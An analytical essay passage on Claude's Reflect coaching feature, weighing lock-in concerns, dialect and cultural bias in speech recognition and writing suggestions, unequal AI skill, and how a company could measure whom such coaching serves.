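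On 12 November, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still listed Reflect only as a July beta. Jalloh (2026) reports in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* that Reflect left beta on 24 November and that users can delete their stored reflections.

### The charge of lock-in

Critics immediately noticed the commercial side of Claude's Reflect feature. Begeek's *Reflect, le pari d’Anthropic pour faire de Claude un outil incontournable* (2026) calls it practical on the surface and very strategic underneath. According to AInauten's *Anthropic’s new Claude feature is quietly selling you on AI*, TechCrunch argued that it presents Claude as an everyday layer of a person's work and quietly reinforces dependence. InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's report, makes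 the most specific complaint, that the feature's advice about Projects ties daily work more closely to Claude and makes people less likely to move to a competitor.

The best reply comes from Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, in Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*. Linthicum says the aim is for people to "get more efficient at meeting their goals" and then, hopefully, to leave Claude or reserve the thinking they care about for themselves. At launch, Reflect couldn't show how long people had spent with Claude, partly because Anthropic hadn't been tracking that time, which its product team "didn't want to maximize". Claude also creates a recap only when somebody opens the page, which suggests the feature isn't meant to draw people in.

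This answers the accusation of encouraging overuse fairly well, but lock-in is a separate issue. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays the same whether she uses Claude for ten minutes a day or three hours. Shorter sessions cost the company less, but it loses revenue if she cancels. So a feature can reduce the time she spends and still benefit the company by making her less likely to leave.

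Suppose the manager of forty flats spends three minutes explaining her firm's rules in each of ten requests a week. Advising her to store the rules in a Project is good advice, because it would save her half an hour a week. A year later, a rival assistant appears that would save her another five minutes a week, but rebuilding her setup there would take two hours. She would need 24 weeks to recover that time, and might reasonably decide not to switch. If she had kept the rules in an ordinary document, moving might take ten minutes, which she would recover in two weeks.

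The company could therefore give nearly the same advice with much less lock-in by suggesting that she write the rules in a document she can give to any assistant, then store a copy in a Project. Reflect's other standard suggestion, to create a skill, also involves less lock-in. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a repeated task, and in December 2025 Anthropic announced an open standard intended to make skills work across AI platforms.

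### What carries over to another assistant

Engadget's reporter had been using Claude to track down statements by executives, and Reflect suggested a fact-checking skill. The resulting template made Claude give its source, its confidence and any caveats for each claim. The reporter found it helpful and wouldn't have thought to ask for it. Anyone could paste the same three questions into a rival product, and they are also sensible to ask of a newspaper article.

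| What the user learns | Does it help with another assistant? | Does it help with no assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair letters need dates | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for a source, a confidence level and caveats | Yes | Yes, when reading other people's claims |
| Write down background that you often repeat | Yes | Somewhat, for instance when training a colleague |
| Keep that background in a Project | Only if she copies it out | No |
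| Use wording that suits this year's model | Perhaps | No |

The rows near the top list lessons a user would want from any teacher. Those near the bottom may still save her time, but they also benefit the company in ways she doesn't share, and she has reason to want to be told that when she gets the tip.

### Who has to change how they speak

Lock-in affects anyone who follows the advice. Other costs of adapting fall on particular groups, and speech recognition has the longest record of this.

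In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) averaged 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the systems were having more trouble with how the Black speakers sounded rather than with their grammar or vocabulary.

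*"I Don't Think These Devices Are Very Culturally Sensitive"* (Mengesha et al., 2021) reports a study in which African Americans kept diaries about voice technology. Participants described changing the way they talked so that the devices would understand them. The errors made them think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was built for other people. No company had set out to coach these users, but the errors were frequent enough to have that effect.

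Error rates have fallen since. When OpenAI released its Whisper model in 2022, Radford and colleagues reported a word error rate of 16.2% on the archive that had supplied Koenecke's recordings of Black speakers. If correcting each error takes three seconds, a 200-word message takes 1.6 minutes to correct at that rate, compared with 3.5 minutes at the 35% rate for Black speakers in 2020 and 1.9 minutes at the 19% rate for white speakers. Black speakers in 2022 would therefore have had roughly the experience that white speakers had in 2020. But the Whisper test had no matched group of white speakers, so it can't show whether the gap has closed. Whisper is now four years old, and current systems are probably better.

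The problem also affects typed prompts. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text in ten varieties of English. Native speakers found more stereotyping, more condescension and poorer comprehension in replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, including Nigerian, Jamaican and African American English, than in replies to standard American and British English.

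A coaching feature that learned only from which prompts succeed could end up telling a Jamaican user to write more like an American. Even if the tip worked, it would wrongly put the burden of adapting on the user instead of the developer. Howard University and Google have taken a better approach by collecting about 600 hours of African American speech to improve speech recognition systems.

### Writing that drifts towards American English

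An assistant can also change how people write even when it understands them well. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this with 118 people in India and the United States. They wrote short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with GPT-4o suggestions that appeared as they typed.

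The suggestions often suited an American writer. They included pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. An Indian participant who typed "S" to begin the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan might see Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson. Indian participants kept about 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, but had to edit them more often, so each one saved them less time. Their writing also became more American in both content and style.

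So the people who gained least from the tool also changed their writing the most. They did so through many small suggestions, each quicker to accept than to correct, rather than through a lesson they could refuse. The experiment covers only pieces written while the suggestions were on, so it doesn't show that anyone's own style changed for good. Somebody who accepts such suggestions every day for years might well drift further. Some may also want American phrasing, for instance when applying to an American firm, and an assistant could ask who their readers are.

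### Does coaching widen the gap or narrow it?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* argues that skill with AI is becoming a new form of economic inequality. It cites Anthropic's finding that people who have used Claude longer succeed more often, though this may partly reflect who signed up early. According to the article, people who already use AI well do more valuable work, become more attractive to employers and pull further ahead, while casual users fall behind whatever their job. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that people can develop skills that help with "whatever large language model you want to use". That may be true, but Anthropic's data can't test it because they cover only Claude.

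If unequal skill is the problem, coaching looks like part of the remedy. Employers train some people, and this seems to work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and found that employers' encouragement and training raised chatbot use and narrowed the differences between groups of workers. But a self-employed cleaner or someone out of a job has no employer to train them. A coach inside a free assistant might be the only training they get, and Anthropic included free accounts in Reflect from the first day.

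Whether coaching narrows the gap between confident users and beginners depends on who receives it as well as who learns most from it. Suppose confident users succeed in 70% of their tasks and beginners in 50%, and coaching raises those rates by 4 and 10 points respectively. Coaching everyone would narrow the gap from 20 points to 14, but coaching only confident users would widen it to 24.

| Who receives the coaching | Confident users, average | Beginners, average | Gap |
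|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 60% of confident users and 10% of beginners | 72.4 | 51 | 21.4 |
| Half of each group | 72 | 55 | 17 |

In this example, coaching helps each beginner more than twice as much as each confident user, but it still widens the gap if confident users are more than two and a half times as likely to receive it. Reflect is at some risk of this because people have to find a page in the settings and have memory switched on. Jalloh argues that the people who get value from these products are increasingly those who know where the features are, because companies add so many without an in-app notice. If the assistant offered coaching once in the conversation, after the tenant had left out the dates for the third time, it would reach people who never explore a settings menu.

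Beginners may not gain more than skilled users. A roadmap for students learning about language models seemed to help the least skilled most, but in Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained more from an AI tutor. Making the assistant better at asking questions is the safer way to narrow the gap, because it helps people who would never take a lesson.

### Measuring whom a coaching feature serves

A company could test whether its coaching serves users by withholding it from a random group for some months and comparing that group with users who have it on three measures.

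The first thing to check is how well people do the underlying task alone. If the letters the manager writes alone become worse than those of uncoached colleagues while her assisted ones improve, the coaching has made her more dependent on the product.

The second measure is success with a rival product, which separates general skill from lock-in. Each person would do similar tasks in her usual account, in a blank account with the same assistant, and with another company's assistant. Suppose the coached group beats the uncoached group by these margins:

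| Where they do the task | Advantage of the coached group |
|---|---|
| Their usual Claude account | 12 points |
| A blank Claude account | 9 points |
| Another company's assistant | 8 points |

About 3 of the 12 points come from material stored in the account, 1 from knowing Claude's particular habits, and 8 from skill she can use elsewhere. If the last figure were 1 instead of 8, the coaching would mostly be training people to use Claude. A company has little incentive to run this test on itself, so outside researchers would probably have to do it.

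Reflect's design makes it hard to interpret what seems the simplest measure, the rate at which people switch coaching off. People can disable Reflect only by stopping Claude from generating memory from past chats. Suppose that among 1,000 users, 50 dislike the recap, but 40 of them want to keep memory, so only 10 turn memory off. Another 60 turn it off for privacy. The company would see 70 people opt out, only 10 of them because of the coaching, and would miss the 40 who put up with the recap or never open the page. A separate switch would be easy to add, and the company would learn much more from it.

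Even then, some people switch coaching off because they have learned what they needed, and others because they found the tips useless, so the assistant should ask why. A low opt-out rate may only mean that few people look at their settings, as with the pension plans. Turning coaching on by default for a random half of users, and offering it to the other half, would show how much of the rate is due to inertia.

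All three measures can look good on average even when one group of users is worse off. If 90% of users gain 8 points and the other 10% lose 12, the average gain is 6. The company would need to report results separately for speakers of different dialects, people writing in a second language and people on free plans, and to count the time each group spends correcting the assistant.
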